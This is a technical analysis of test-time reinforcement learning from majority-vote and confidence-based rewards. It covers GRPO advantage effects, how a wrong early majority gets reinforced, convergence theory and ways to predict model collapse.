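A wrong label pushes the model toward the wrong answer on that question. Unless the vote was close enough for the next sample to reverse it, any improvement on that question has to come from training on other questions, which changes the same weights. There is evidence for such transfer. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time and found substantial gains on the benchmarks it had not trained on. In another study, He and colleagues trained a smaller model on six problems, one at a time, using its own confidence as the reward. The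 highest-reward responses to these problems were mostly wrong, yet on two other problems the model went from wrong answers to right ones. Training may have improved the models' reasoning, or only taught them to finish their solutions and state answers in the expected form.

Zuo and colleagues also compare TTRL with reinforcement learning on the true answers to the same test questions, which they call "leakage" and regard as the practical upper limit. On MATH-500 the two accuracy curves nearly coincide. Some similarity is expected, because the vote on MATH-500 is usually right and the two procedures therefore give the same rewards for most questions. The comparison would be more informative on AIME, where many of the voted labels are wrong.

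### The lucky-hit argument

On AIME, Zuo and colleagues found that 92% of the rewards were correct at a stage when only 37% of the pseudo-labels were. They attribute this to "lucky hits", in which a wrong response differs from a wrong pseudo-label and so correctly gets a reward of 0. A weak model makes many different mistakes, so most of its wrong responses differ from the pseudo-label even when that label is wrong. Before training, the most frequent answer accounted for only 16.6% of responses.

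Suppose the right answer to a question is 7 and eight rollouts end in 5, 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. The pseudo-label is 5, the most common answer. The two 5s wrongly receive a reward of 1 and the other six responses rightly receive 0, so reward accuracy is 75% even though the label is wrong. In general, if the wrong label has vote share v and a fraction c of the rollouts are correct, reward accuracy is 1 − v − c, which here is 1 − 0.25 − 0 = 0.75.

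The arithmetic is sound, but it says little about what the model learns. With f = 25%, GRPO gives each of the two 5s an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six responses −0.58. The only answer that gets a push upwards is the wrong one. To see the effect, suppose the policy gave 5 a probability of 25%, each of the six other sampled answers 11%, and the correct 7 the remaining 9%. As in the bridge example, treat each answer as a single unit with its own score, and let one step raise that score by 0.2 times the sum of its advantages:

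| | 5 (wrong) | Other six (wrong) | 7 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25% | 66% | 9% |
| After one step | 42% | 50% | 8% |

The right answer becomes less likely even though three quarters of the rewards were right. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so the update doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of an answer that no rollout reached. The right answer gains a little probability from the six answers that the update penalises, but loses more to the answer 5.

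A high reward accuracy is also easy to get with a weak model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 12.9% of AIME problems correctly before training, so a rule that gave every response a 0 without reading it would have a reward accuracy of roughly 87%. But it would teach the model nothing, because all the advantages would be zero. Compared with that 87%, 92% is a modest improvement. Zuo and colleagues observe that the rewards may become more accurate as the model gets weaker, which is a reason to be cautious about using reward accuracy to measure the quality of the training signal.

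The fraction of 1s that go to correct responses is more informative than the 92% accuracy across all rewards, and it can be estimated from the published figures. If the most frequent answer makes up 16.6% of responses, about one response in six gets a 1. Of all rewards, 8% are wrong. On a wrongly labelled question, there are at least as many undeserved 1s as undeserved 0s, because the winning answer has at least as many votes as the right one. Undeserved 1s must then make up between 4% and 8% of all responses, or between a quarter and a half of all the 1s, which leaves roughly half to three quarters of the 1s going to correct responses. This estimate is approximate because it combines averages that may not come from exactly the same step.

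Positive rewards are much more accurate on easier problems. In the full TTRL run on MATH that *TRUER* audits, 94.05% of all rewards were correct, and 92.79% of the 1s went to correct responses. Among 92,160 responses to a fixed series of questions, the vote gave a 1 to 4,012 incorrect responses and a 0 to 1,088 correct ones, an imbalance one would expect.

#### When there are few possible answers

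The argument also depends on there being many possible answers. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options, the right answer is C, and eight rollouts give B four times, C three times and D once. B becomes the label, so only the response that chose D gets the correct reward. With two options and a wrong label, v and c add up to 1, so every reward on the question is wrong.

*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) tests this on medical questions by changing only the answer space. TTRL steadily improved accuracy with free-form answers but collapsed with four options. The gap between reward accuracy and label accuracy stayed positive for open-ended answers and vanished for multiple choice. The multiple-choice format probably partly explains TTRL's poor results on GPQA, although a model trained for mathematics may also lack the necessary scientific knowledge. An open answer space doesn't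 guarantee success, as the failure on Minerva shows.

*TR-ICRL* (2026) makes the same argument, under the name "lucky reward", for a method that puts the rewards into the prompt and doesn't change the weights. Its label accuracy on AIME 2024 was 16.56% and its reward accuracy was 71.71%. By the formula above, about a third of the rewards on wrongly labelled questions were wrong, compared with about an eighth for TTRL. Lucky hits are evidently less common in some settings than in others, even on the same test. They also become rarer when training concentrates the answers. If the 5s in the example grew from 25% to 80% of the rollouts, reward accuracy on that question would fall from 75% to at most 20%.

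### How GRPO weights a doubtful vote

In the example, the two 5s receive a large advantage because they are few. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* argues that this is backwards for pseudo-labels. A rare success on a hard question deserves emphasis when the rewards come from an answer key. But when they come from a vote, few rewards of 1 mean that the model's answers barely agreed and the label is more likely to be wrong, so the method gives the largest advantages to the responses with the least reliable labels. Yan and colleagues make the same point.

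The effect on a whole question is smaller than the advantage of a single response suggests, because a larger advantage goes to fewer responses. If 25% of the group gets +1.73, the total upward push per rollout is 0.43, compared with 0.50 when half the group gets +1.00. Without division by the standard deviation, the totals would be 0.19 and 0.25. Normalisation therefore raises the weight of a question with a 25% vote share from 75% to 87% of the weight of a question with a 50% share. For a question with a 10% share, the weight rises from 36% to 60%. This distorts the weighting, but questions with these weaker votes still count for less than a question with a 50% share.

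*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models with rewards, notes that dividing by the standard deviation increases the advantages on questions where nearly all answers are wrong and on those where nearly all are right. In the voting loop, the second case is a question on which nearly all responses agree. At a vote share of 90%, each dissenting response gets an advantage of −3.00. If the majority is wrong, a dissenting response with the correct answer is therefore heavily penalized.

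Changing the reward values does not necessarily help. EMPO, one of the methods that He and colleagues review, replaces the reward of 0 or 1 with the fraction of responses that have the same meaning. In the example, each 5 would get 2/8 and every other answer 1/8. This gap is smaller, but GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58.

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tests this directly by removing the normalisation from TTRL for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Accuracy rises from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500. What changed is not entirely clear, because the table describes the removal of normalisation while the text describes a different procedure, fixed advantages that depend only on the label. Subtracting the mean without dividing would give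 +0.75 and −0.25 in the example, while the paper's full method uses +1 for every response that matches the label and −1 for every other.

With fixed values of ±1, the advantages no longer add up to zero. In the example they add up to −4, so the update pushes probability away from the sampled responses as a whole and gives the unsampled 7 a small push upwards. In the same one-step calculation, 5 would rise to 40% instead of 42%, and 7 would still fall, but to 8.5% instead of 7.6%. The wrong answer still gains most, because fixed values limit the effect of a wrong label without correcting it.

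The paper's other experiments suggest a modest benefit. Adding fixed advantages to a method that already selected its training responses more carefully raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 46.1% to 47.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 40.0% to 41.5% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 38.7% to 39.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The gains across all three models are encouraging, but the larger gain on AIME in the first test was measured on only 30 problems.

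### Rewards from the model's confidence

Voting requires many responses and a way of deciding whether two answers are the same. That is easy for numbers and difficult for essays. Certainty-based rewards avoid both requirements, because they score each response on its own. GRPO can then use these scores in place of the 0s and 1s. He and colleagues collect the formulas. Let y be a response of |y| tokens, π_t the model's distribution over the next token at position t, H its entropy and U the uniform distribution over the vocabulary:

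| Reward | Formula | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | −(1/\|y\|) Σₜ H(π_t) | the model has few plausible continuations at each position |
| Sequence probability | Πₜ π_t(yₜ) | the response as a whole is likely |
| Trajectory entropy | (1/\|y\|) Σₜ log π_t(yₜ) | the chosen tokens are likely on average |
| Self-certainty | (1/\|y\|) Σₜ KL(U ‖ π_t) | each distribution is far from uniform |

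Sequence probability is the product of a response's token probabilities, while trajectory entropy is based on their average logarithm. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a sequence probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has 0.00003, but the average log-probability is the same for both. Sequence probability therefore favours short responses regardless of their quality.

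Token entropy and self-certainty look like two ways of measuring the same thing, but they can disagree. Imagine a vocabulary of four tokens and two possible distributions at some position:

| | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy reward | −0.59 | −0.79 |
| Log-probability of a top token | −0.16 | −0.71 |
| Self-certainty | 0.90 | 1.27 |

The entropy reward is higher for the first distribution, where one token has most of the probability. Self-certainty is higher for the second, which splits most of the probability about evenly between two tokens and gives almost none to the other two. Self-certainty averages the logarithms of all the probabilities in the vocabulary with equal weight, so very unlikely tokens affect it strongly. A model can therefore score well on it even when a few continuations are about equally likely.

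With the trajectory-entropy reward held fixed and a KL penalty of strength τ towards the current policy, the best new policy is proportional to π(y | x) raised to the power 1 + 1/(τ|y|), which sharpens the distribution. For τ = 0.01 and responses of 100 tokens, the power is 2. Two responses with probabilities of 60% and 40% would then move to 69% and 31%, whether or not the more likely one is correct. He and colleagues found that optimizing these rewards too far led to repetitive text or very short responses, depending on the reward formula.

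Another variant, RLSF, bases the reward only on the tokens of the final answer and rewards the gap in probability between the most probable token and the runner-up. Confident but irrelevant phrasing in the reasoning therefore doesn't affect the reward. But RLSF still scores each response separately, so if one rollout in eight gives a very confident wrong answer, it can receive the highest reward even when the other seven agree on the right one.

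Comparing voting with these methods requires some care because "label accuracy" has a different meaning in each case. Certainty-based rewards involve no vote, and He and colleagues use the term for the fraction of questions on which the response with the highest confidence is correct.

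## Why a wrong early majority takes over

A vote and a confidence score both reward a response for matching what the model already tends to say. For the vote, the effect can be shown with a few lines of algebra, first for a single vote with the model's weights fixed, and then for the votes that follow an update.

### The error of a single vote

Take a question with only two possible answers and a model that gives the right one with probability ρ. The model writes m responses, where m is odd so that the vote can't tie. Wang and colleagues describe the vote's error with two quantities. B is 1 if the population majority is wrong (ρ is below ½) and 0 if it is right. V is the probability that the sampled majority differs from the population majority. When the population majority is right, the label is wrong only if the sample misses that majority, which has probability V. When the population majority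 is wrong, the label is wrong unless the sample misses it, which has probability 1 − V. The probability U of a wrong label is therefore

U = (1 − B)V + B(1 − V) = B + (1 − 2B)V.

B depends on the model and not on the number of samples. V does depend on it, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, gives

V ≤ e^(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

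So V shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. This helps if ρ is above ½. If ρ is below ½, a larger sample makes a right label less likely, because only sampling variation can produce one and a larger sample reduces that variation.

Suppose the model is right 40% of the time, so that (ρ − ½)² = 0.01. With 65 samples, V is at most e^(−1.3), or 27%, and the label is wrong with a probability of at least 73%. With 257 samples, V is at most 0.6% and the label is wrong at least 99.4% of the time. The bound is loose for small samples, and the exact binomial probabilities are worse:

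| Samples | Bound on error, model right 40% | Exact error, model right 40% | Exact error, model right 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 2% | 60% | 40% |
| 9 | at least 16% | 73% | 27% |
| 65 | at least 73% | 95% | 5% |
| 257 | at least 99.4% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

When the model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, a majority vote has a lower chance of giving the correct label than a single response does, and taking more samples lowers that chance further.

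Let α be the fraction of questions in a test set whose population majority is wrong. If ρ is at least γ away from ½ on every question, the average label error differs from α by at most e^(−2mγ²). With α = 30%, γ = 0.1 and 257 samples, between 29.4% and 30.6% of labels will be wrong on average, and more sampling can't bring that more than 0.6 percentage points below 30%. Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 rollouts on AMC and found, as expected, that larger samples made the pseudo-labels and the accuracy curve steadier. Their training method, which updates more cautiously when the vote is close, also targets V, because B can't be detected within the loop without outside information.

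With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half of the probability, but the result is otherwise the same. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that a vote over many sampled answers amplifies the most probable one, right or wrong, and calls voting "blind to systematic bias". When the most probable answer is wrong, a small sample may still favor a different one by chance. That answer must be right if there are only two possible answers, but if there are twenty, it may also be wrong.

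### What an update does to the odds

A wrong label produces one wrong answer when the weights are fixed, but training on it also changes the next vote. Starting from the KL-penalized objective given earlier, He and colleagues calculate the size of that change (they write β for the strength of the penalty, which this report calls τ).

Hold the label fixed, and let r(y) be 1 for responses that end in it and 0 for all others. Let π_k be the current policy, which also serves as the reference. The optimiser looks for the new policy π that maximises

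Σ π(y) r(y) − τ Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_k(y)),

where both sums run over all responses and the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total. The derivative with respect to π(y), which is r(y) − τ log(π(y)/π_k(y)) − τ, must then be the same for every response, so

π(y) ∝ π_k(y) e^(r(y)/τ).

Responses that end in the majority answer gain a factor of e^(1/τ) before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If the majority answer had probability p, it now has

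p e^(1/τ) / (p e^(1/τ) + 1 − p).

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of all other answers. A full step multiplies the majority answer's odds by e^(1/τ), whether or not that answer is correct.

Let the factor be 2, which corresponds to τ ≈ 1.44. The model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.40, the right one with probability 0.35 and various others with a total of 0.25. If the wrong answer wins every vote, its odds go from 2/3 to 4/3, 8/3, 16/3 and 32/3:

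| Full steps | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.250 | 0.179 |
| 2 | 0.727 | 0.159 | 0.114 |
| 3 | 0.842 | 0.092 | 0.066 |
| 4 | 0.914 | 0.050 | 0.036 |

The early steps matter most. Before training, the right answer would win a vote over 64 rollouts about a third of the time. After one full step, its chance of winning is well under 1%, although the model still gives it in a quarter of its answers. After four steps, the chance that at least one of eight samples is right has dropped from 97% to 34%.

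If the right answer instead starts at 0.40 and a wrong one at 0.35, the table stays the same, except that pass@1 rises from 40% to 91%. A test set usually contains both kinds of question, so average accuracy can rise while the model gets worse on some of them. If half the questions are of each kind, four steps raise average pass@1 from 37.5% to 48.2%, even though half of the training labels are wrong at every step. The average rises because the model becomes reliable on questions where the right answer started slightly ahead, and this gain is larger than the loss on the others.

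If this continued indefinitely and no question affected any other, pass@1 would approach 1 − α, the fraction of questions on which the population majority was initially right. On MATH-500, Wang and colleagues found that an adapted Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved about 90% of the problems that the initial vote had solved, and an adapted Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct solved nearly all of them. Both models also solved some problems on which the initial vote had failed, so 1 − α is not a strict ceiling, and sharpening each question independently cannot fully explain the results.

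### The convergence theorem and its assumptions

He et al. turn the one-step calculation into a theorem. If the majority answer stays the same and its probability rises at every step, that probability converges to 1, and the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/τ) per step. The responses that end in the majority answer keep their original relative probabilities, so the model would still reach that answer in different ways.

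A steady rise is not enough to prove this. A probability that goes 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, with each gain half the size of the last, rises forever but never passes 0.60. The proof in the paper's appendix makes the stronger assumption that each real update covers at least some fixed fraction η_min of the distance to the full step, which rules out this case.

Even then, one line of the proof has an inequality pointing the wrong way. Write a for e^(1/τ). The full step closes a fraction (a − 1)p / (1 + (a − 1)p) of the gap between p and 1. The proof treats this fraction as at least (a − 1)/a, but that is its largest possible value, which it reaches only at p = 1. The repair is simple. The fraction grows with p, and p never falls below its starting value p₀, so the fraction is always at least

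c = (a − 1)p₀ / (1 + (a − 1)p₀),

and the gap shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − η_min c per step. The probability still converges to 1, and still geometrically, but the guaranteed rate is slower. For a factor of 2 and a start at 0.40, c is 0.29, compared with 0.5 in the published inequality. The rate e^(−1/τ) in the theorem itself holds only in the limit and only if every update is a full step. Real updates are far smaller.

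The compounding also depends on updating the reference policy along with the model. If the penalty always compared the model with the original one, the full-step formula would apply only once, and the wrong answer's probability in the example would settle at 0.57 however long training lasted.

The assumption that the majority answer never changes is more doubtful. He et al. argue that with enough rollouts the sampled majority is the most probable answer, and that an answer whose probability keeps rising stays the most probable. To check this, they trained on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, for 50 steps each with 1,024 rollouts per step, and the majority answer never changed. On one problem, its probability rose from 12.7% at the first step to 39.4% at the tenth, 91.1% at the twentieth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. On the other three, it ended between 98.5% and 99.4%.

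These runs fit the theorem well, but they exclude the two things most likely to break it, sampling noise and other questions. On one of the four problems, the winning answer started with only 6.6% of the probability. With eight rollouts, the number He and colleagues normally train with, such an answer would get about half a vote on average, and almost any answer could win the first round.

In a second check, the researchers sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems, fixed each label by a single majority vote and made 1,024 updates towards those labels. Agreement with the labels reached 100%, as the formula predicts for a constant reward, but accuracy on AIME and AMC fell to zero. The theorem does not cover this drop, because it describes one question at a time and the training questions did not include those benchmarks.

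### When two answers are close

How much room there is for the majority to change depends on how strongly an update favours it. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the average push for two answers and three samples per question. If the first answer has probability p, its log-odds move in proportion to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

F is positive when p is above ½ and negative when p is below it, so the average push is always towards the current majority. The push is zero at an exact tie and small near a tie. At p = 0.55 it is about a quarter of its maximum, which occurs at p ≈ 0.79. Random variation in the individual votes can therefore outweigh the average push near a tie, and the answer that started ahead may fall behind.

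Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derive the probability of such an upset. Suppose that each answer has its own adjustable score (its logit) and that two answers start close together, ahead of the rest. For small steps, the runner-up wins with probability

P(Z > g / (σ√η)),

where Z is a standard normal variable, g is the initial gap between the two logits, η is the step size and σ summarises the noise of the votes. In their illustration, with ten options and eight samples per vote, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. Smaller steps favour the leader, because they average over more votes before the matter is settled. By the same formula, a quarter of the step size would double g/(σ√η) and cut the runner-up's chance to about 15%.

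In a real network, the scores of all the answers depend on the same weights, so lowering the score of a third or fourth answer also changes the scores of the two leading answers, and not always equally. If the weights link a leading answer more closely to the losing answers, its score falls with theirs. Hwang and colleagues found this side effect large enough to make predictions that ignored it inaccurate.

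They tested their account on ten-option multiple-choice questions, using three models of between one and seven billion parameters. They considered a question decided once one answer reached a probability of 0.95. In the sets of questions where training continued after that point, none of the 1,792 decided questions changed its answer. So the theorem's assumption holds well once a question is decided, but it often fails before then. When 64 questions shared weights during training, the answer that led at the start won on only 68% of them, compared with 83% when each question was trained alone.

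The experiment left out questions on which the model was already nearly certain, so upsets should be rarer on an ordinary test set. It also used single-token answers and no KL penalty, and long chains of reasoning may behave differently. On 113 of the 500 questions, the smaller Qwen model's leading answer was wrong and its runner-up was right, so an upset would replace a wrong answer with a right one. But the noise doesn't favour the correct answer. Lin and colleagues see the same early period in full training runs, where the right answer survives for a while as a competitive minority before it disappears.

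### Training on one problem at a time

He et al. also studied how training with few rollouts affects individual problems. They took 25 random problems from MATH-500 and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each separately, for 100 passes with eight rollouts per pass. The reward was the average log-probability of a response's tokens, not a vote, so the experiment tests the general idea of sharpening rather than the theorem about majorities. They recorded whether the model's greedy answer was right.

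On 22 of the 25 problems, training made the model more confident without changing whether its greedy answer was correct. Of the other three greedy answers, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

These three exceptions look less like corrections given which responses the reward favoured. On the two problems that improved, the greedy answer was wrong at first, but the highest-reward response was usually right. Training moved the model towards responses that it already had more confidence in overall but that greedy decoding had not found. On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward response alternated between right and wrong. So a model can change its answer without new information about the question if greedy decoding and the reward favour different answers at the start.

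The same reading helps explain the earlier experiment on six problems, in which the model trained on mostly wrong responses but corrected two problems it had not trained on. It had also corrected these two when it trained on each alone. The model already tended towards the right answer on them, and becoming more confident in general was apparently enough to make it give that answer, even though the training problems taught it wrong ones. However, two problems already known to be correctable are weak evidence of how often this happens.

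A larger experiment in the same paper does use votes and is better evidence. He and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of many competition problems, then trained only on 32 problems where the majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. In a few early steps, one or two labels were correct, presumably because training used votes over only eight responses. After about 100 steps, every label was wrong and agreement kept rising, as expected from the sharpening result. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved.

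### Why other questions can improve

Training on wrong labels can still help a model, even though those labels sharpen wrong answers. To explain this, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that we should look at the whole batch rather than the single question. An optimiser adds up the gradients (the directions in which each question would change the weights) over a batch and makes one update. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, they found that less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question's own gradient, and the rest came from the other questions.

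The total effect of the errors depends on how closely their gradients align. Gradients that share a direction add up in proportion to their number, while unrelated ones partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of that number. Wilson and colleagues measured the average cosine between the gradients of different questions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. On questions where the majority answer was right, the average was about 0.022 with rewards from the true answers. For the errors that the vote introduced, it was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward.

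Even a cosine of 0.022 means that about 0.15 of each gradient's length (the square root of 0.022) points in a shared direction. In a batch of 100 questions, the shared parts add up to about 15 units. If 30 of the labels are wrong and each adds an error one unit long in an unrelated direction, the errors add up to about √30, or 5.5 units. With 400 questions and 120 wrong labels, the shared parts add up to about 60 units and the errors to about 11. The larger batch's update therefore points closer to the right direction, even though the proportion of wrong labels is the same.

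In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the 256 questions. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the update from the majority-vote rewards still raised the expected true reward on 82% of those 76. On average, a question's own wrong label had almost no effect on its expected true reward, and nearly all of the increase came from the other questions in the batch.

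They also followed the effect on problems outside the training set. Among 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, the original model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of training on other problems with voted labels, the majority was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would change. Only 4.4% of the majorities that had been right became wrong. The single-question account leaves out this influence from other questions. Sharpening describes the effect of a question's own label, and if that were the only effect, the question's population majority would decide the outcome. In a batch, the other questions can change that majority before the question's own label has had much influence.

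Wilson and colleagues trained a model for 20 steps on voted labels and, separately, on true answers to the same problems. On all of MATH-500, accuracy on a single sample rose by 23.7 percentage points with voted labels and 26.2 with true answers. The accuracy of the majority answer over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voted labels and to 84.5% with true answers. Voted labels therefore gave about 90% of the single-sample improvement that true answers gave, but only about a quarter of the majority improvement. This means that the model trained on voted labels mostly learned to give its existing majority answer more reliably, and to a lesser extent to find better answers. These were short runs on one model, from a family that tends to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so the split may differ in longer runs or with other models.

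The cancellation also requires the mistakes to be unrelated. To test this, Wilson and colleagues reversed some of the correct rewards. When they reversed 20% at random, the expected update kept its direction. When they reversed the same fraction by a common rule, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, its cosine with the correct update fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31% by this rule, the cosine was −0.13, so training would have pushed slightly away from the right direction. A misconception that affects many questions in the same way would act like such a rule.

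Ding's model shows how a parameter shared between questions can lead to wrong answers even if the initial majorities are mostly right. The model has many two-answer questions, some leaning one way and some the other, and one common parameter that shifts all of them towards the same answer. Each question also has private parameters that learn only from that question, while the common parameter learns from all of them. While the questions are still undecided, a small accidental shift in the common parameter changes some majorities. Training on those new majorities shifts the parameter further in the same direction, and in the end every question can get the same answer. In a small Transformer that compared sums of digits, this never happened when Ding built the network so that no common shift was possible, and it returned when he added one back. This is a toy task, and a language model has many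 shared directions instead of one, but the same mechanism lets training on some questions correct the answers to others in Wilson and colleagues' experiments.

It is hard to tell from either study which effect is stronger at test time. Wilson and colleagues drew new problems for every batch, but expect errors to accumulate when a model returns to the same problems. TTRL, by contrast, makes 80 passes over the 30 AIME problems.

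## Telling before and during a run whether it will fail

A run can fail in two ways. The model can collapse, which ruins its accuracy on every benchmark, or it can keep a good average accuracy while losing the right answers to some of the questions it trains on. Almost any test will reveal a collapse, but lost answers are easier to miss because gains on other questions offset them in the average.

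### Difficulty

MATH-500 sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately:

| Level | Accuracy before | After | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9% | 71.2% | 45.4 | 61% | 2,339 → 624 |
| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | 43.2 | 64% | 2,125 → 614 |
| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 40.0 | 63% | 2,121 → 672 |
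| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | 26.2 | 39% | 1,775 → 784 |
| 5 | 22.3% | 39.2% | 16.8 | 22% | 1,751 → 985 |

Zuo and colleagues conclude that the model has too little knowledge to learn much from the hardest problems. The share of errors removed hardly changes over the first three difficulty levels and then drops, so the loop seems to work about equally well until the problems become too hard for the model.

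Accuracy before training was a poor guide to the gain. Levels 1 and 5 started less than four points apart and ended 32 points apart. The untrained model also did worse on level 1, the easiest problems, than on level 3, probably because many of its level 1 responses reached the 3,072-token limit before giving an answer. Those responses averaged 2,339 tokens, and training cut that to about a quarter. Part of the large gain on easy problems therefore probably comes from learning to answer within the limit.

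Training on very hard questions brings little gain but also risks little loss. On AIME 2025, Lin and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 0% both before and after training. They saw the worst damage at intermediate difficulty, where a model is right often enough to have accuracy to lose, but a plausible wrong answer can win the vote. They report that intervening during training helps most when initial pass@1 is between about 30% and 70%. But measuring pass@1 requires an answer key, so someone without one has to guess whether a model falls in this range.

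### The number of different questions

He and colleagues tested the effect of training-set size with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and questions from DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 competition problems. They trained on random subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 questions, each for 600 steps with 32 questions per step. The model saw each question 600 times in the smallest subset and about once in the largest.

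The runs with 32 and 128 questions stayed stable, and all the larger ones collapsed. When He et al. repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the runs with 32 questions never collapsed and those with 512 always did. So repeating the same questions hundreds of times was safer for the model as a whole than showing it thousands of new ones. The threshold lies between 128 and 512 questions for this model and these settings, and may well differ for others.

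He et al. suggest that a model trained on few questions overfits to them without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the training questions, was 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 questions and about twice that with 512.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, offer a different explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and accuracy levelled off without collapsing. By the end, the model gave the same answer every time to nearly every problem. When all the rollouts for a question agree, their advantages are zero, so a small set soon stops changing the weights, while a large set keeps supplying questions on which the rollouts disagree.

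The KL measurement does not distinguish between these explanations, since a model that has stopped receiving updates also stays close to where it started. In either case, the outcome depends on how many different questions the model sees, which is a problem for a model that adapts to a long stream. In another run by Shafayat and colleagues, on 17,398 DAPO problems with 16 per step, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, when the model had seen 6,400 to 9,600 different questions. A deployed model that trained on every incoming question might reach that number quickly.

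He and colleagues also compared the two situations, with 40 questions per step in both. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, its accuracy rose and then levelled off, and its score on AIME 2024 also rose. When it trained on the full DAPO set, its accuracy rose and then fell. They call test-time training a safe application of the method.

Their strongest support for this is the run described earlier, in which a model trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were wrong and still improved slightly on other benchmarks. Over 200 steps, its accuracy stayed between roughly 4% and 6% on AIME 2024 and between 33% and 38% on AMC. The run is good evidence that a few dozen wrong labels need not ruin a model, but by the end the model was wrong on all 32 training problems.

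### Model Collapse Step

Some models train for much longer than others on the same large training set before they collapse. He et al. measured this with the *Model Collapse Step*, the training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1% when a model trains on its own majority votes. They proposed using it to choose a base model. A lab planning an expensive run of reinforcement learning with true answers could first train each candidate without them and compare how long each takes to collapse.

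To test the idea, He and colleagues took seven models and also trained each on DAPO-17k with true answers, then measured the gain on AIME 2024. They compared Model Collapse Step with a common alternative, the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 before any training:

| Model | Model Collapse Step | Gain from true answers (points) | Pass@256 minus pass@1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
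| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 | 56.7 |

Model Collapse Step ranks the models in the order of their gains, apart from one tie. Its rank correlation with those gains is 0.99, compared with 0.85 for the pass@k difference. Pass@k is also unreliable on multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing at random among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries.

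The test was small, covering seven models and one benchmark of 30 problems, but the result is strong enough to take seriously. However, it concerns gains from training on true answers. No one has tested whether a later collapse on DAPO also predicts a larger gain from test-time training on a small set.

A more basic problem is that the measure needs the true answers, although He and colleagues list it as requiring no ground truth. They compute reward accuracy from those answers, so nobody can tell when it drops below 1% without them. A practitioner could instead watch for agreement close to 100%, but a healthy run on easy questions can reach that too.

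The threshold, an average reward accuracy below 1%, is also extreme. On a wrongly labelled question, reward accuracy is the share of rollouts that give a wrong answer different from the pseudo-label. To fall below the threshold, the model has to give the same wrong answer in almost every rollout on almost every question. Its accuracy will have collapsed well before then. This delay may explain why He and colleagues describe Qwen3-1.7B-Base as collapsing within 20 steps in one experiment but list its Model Collapse Step as 172 in another, both with the setting that causes the fastest collapse.

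That fast setting is meant to reduce the computation the measure needs. It splits each batch into mini-batches of one question, so the weights change many times per step. The seven models then took a total of 662 steps to collapse. He et al. estimate that this uses 1.19 billion tokens, while training all seven on true answers uses 6.66 billion, or 5.6 times as many. Their estimate assumes 32 questions per step, and with their listed default of 64 the ratio would be 2.8. The fast version is also less precise. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed at step 19 and Qwen2.5-1.5B at step 112, although both gained 4.0 points from training on true answers.

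#### Earlier training and entropy

A model's earlier training strongly affects whether a run fails. In experiments by He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B was compared with a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from its R1 reasoning model. Reward accuracy fell close to zero by step 200 for the original model but stayed above 80% for the fine-tuned one. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a fine-tuned version improved at first and collapsed later.

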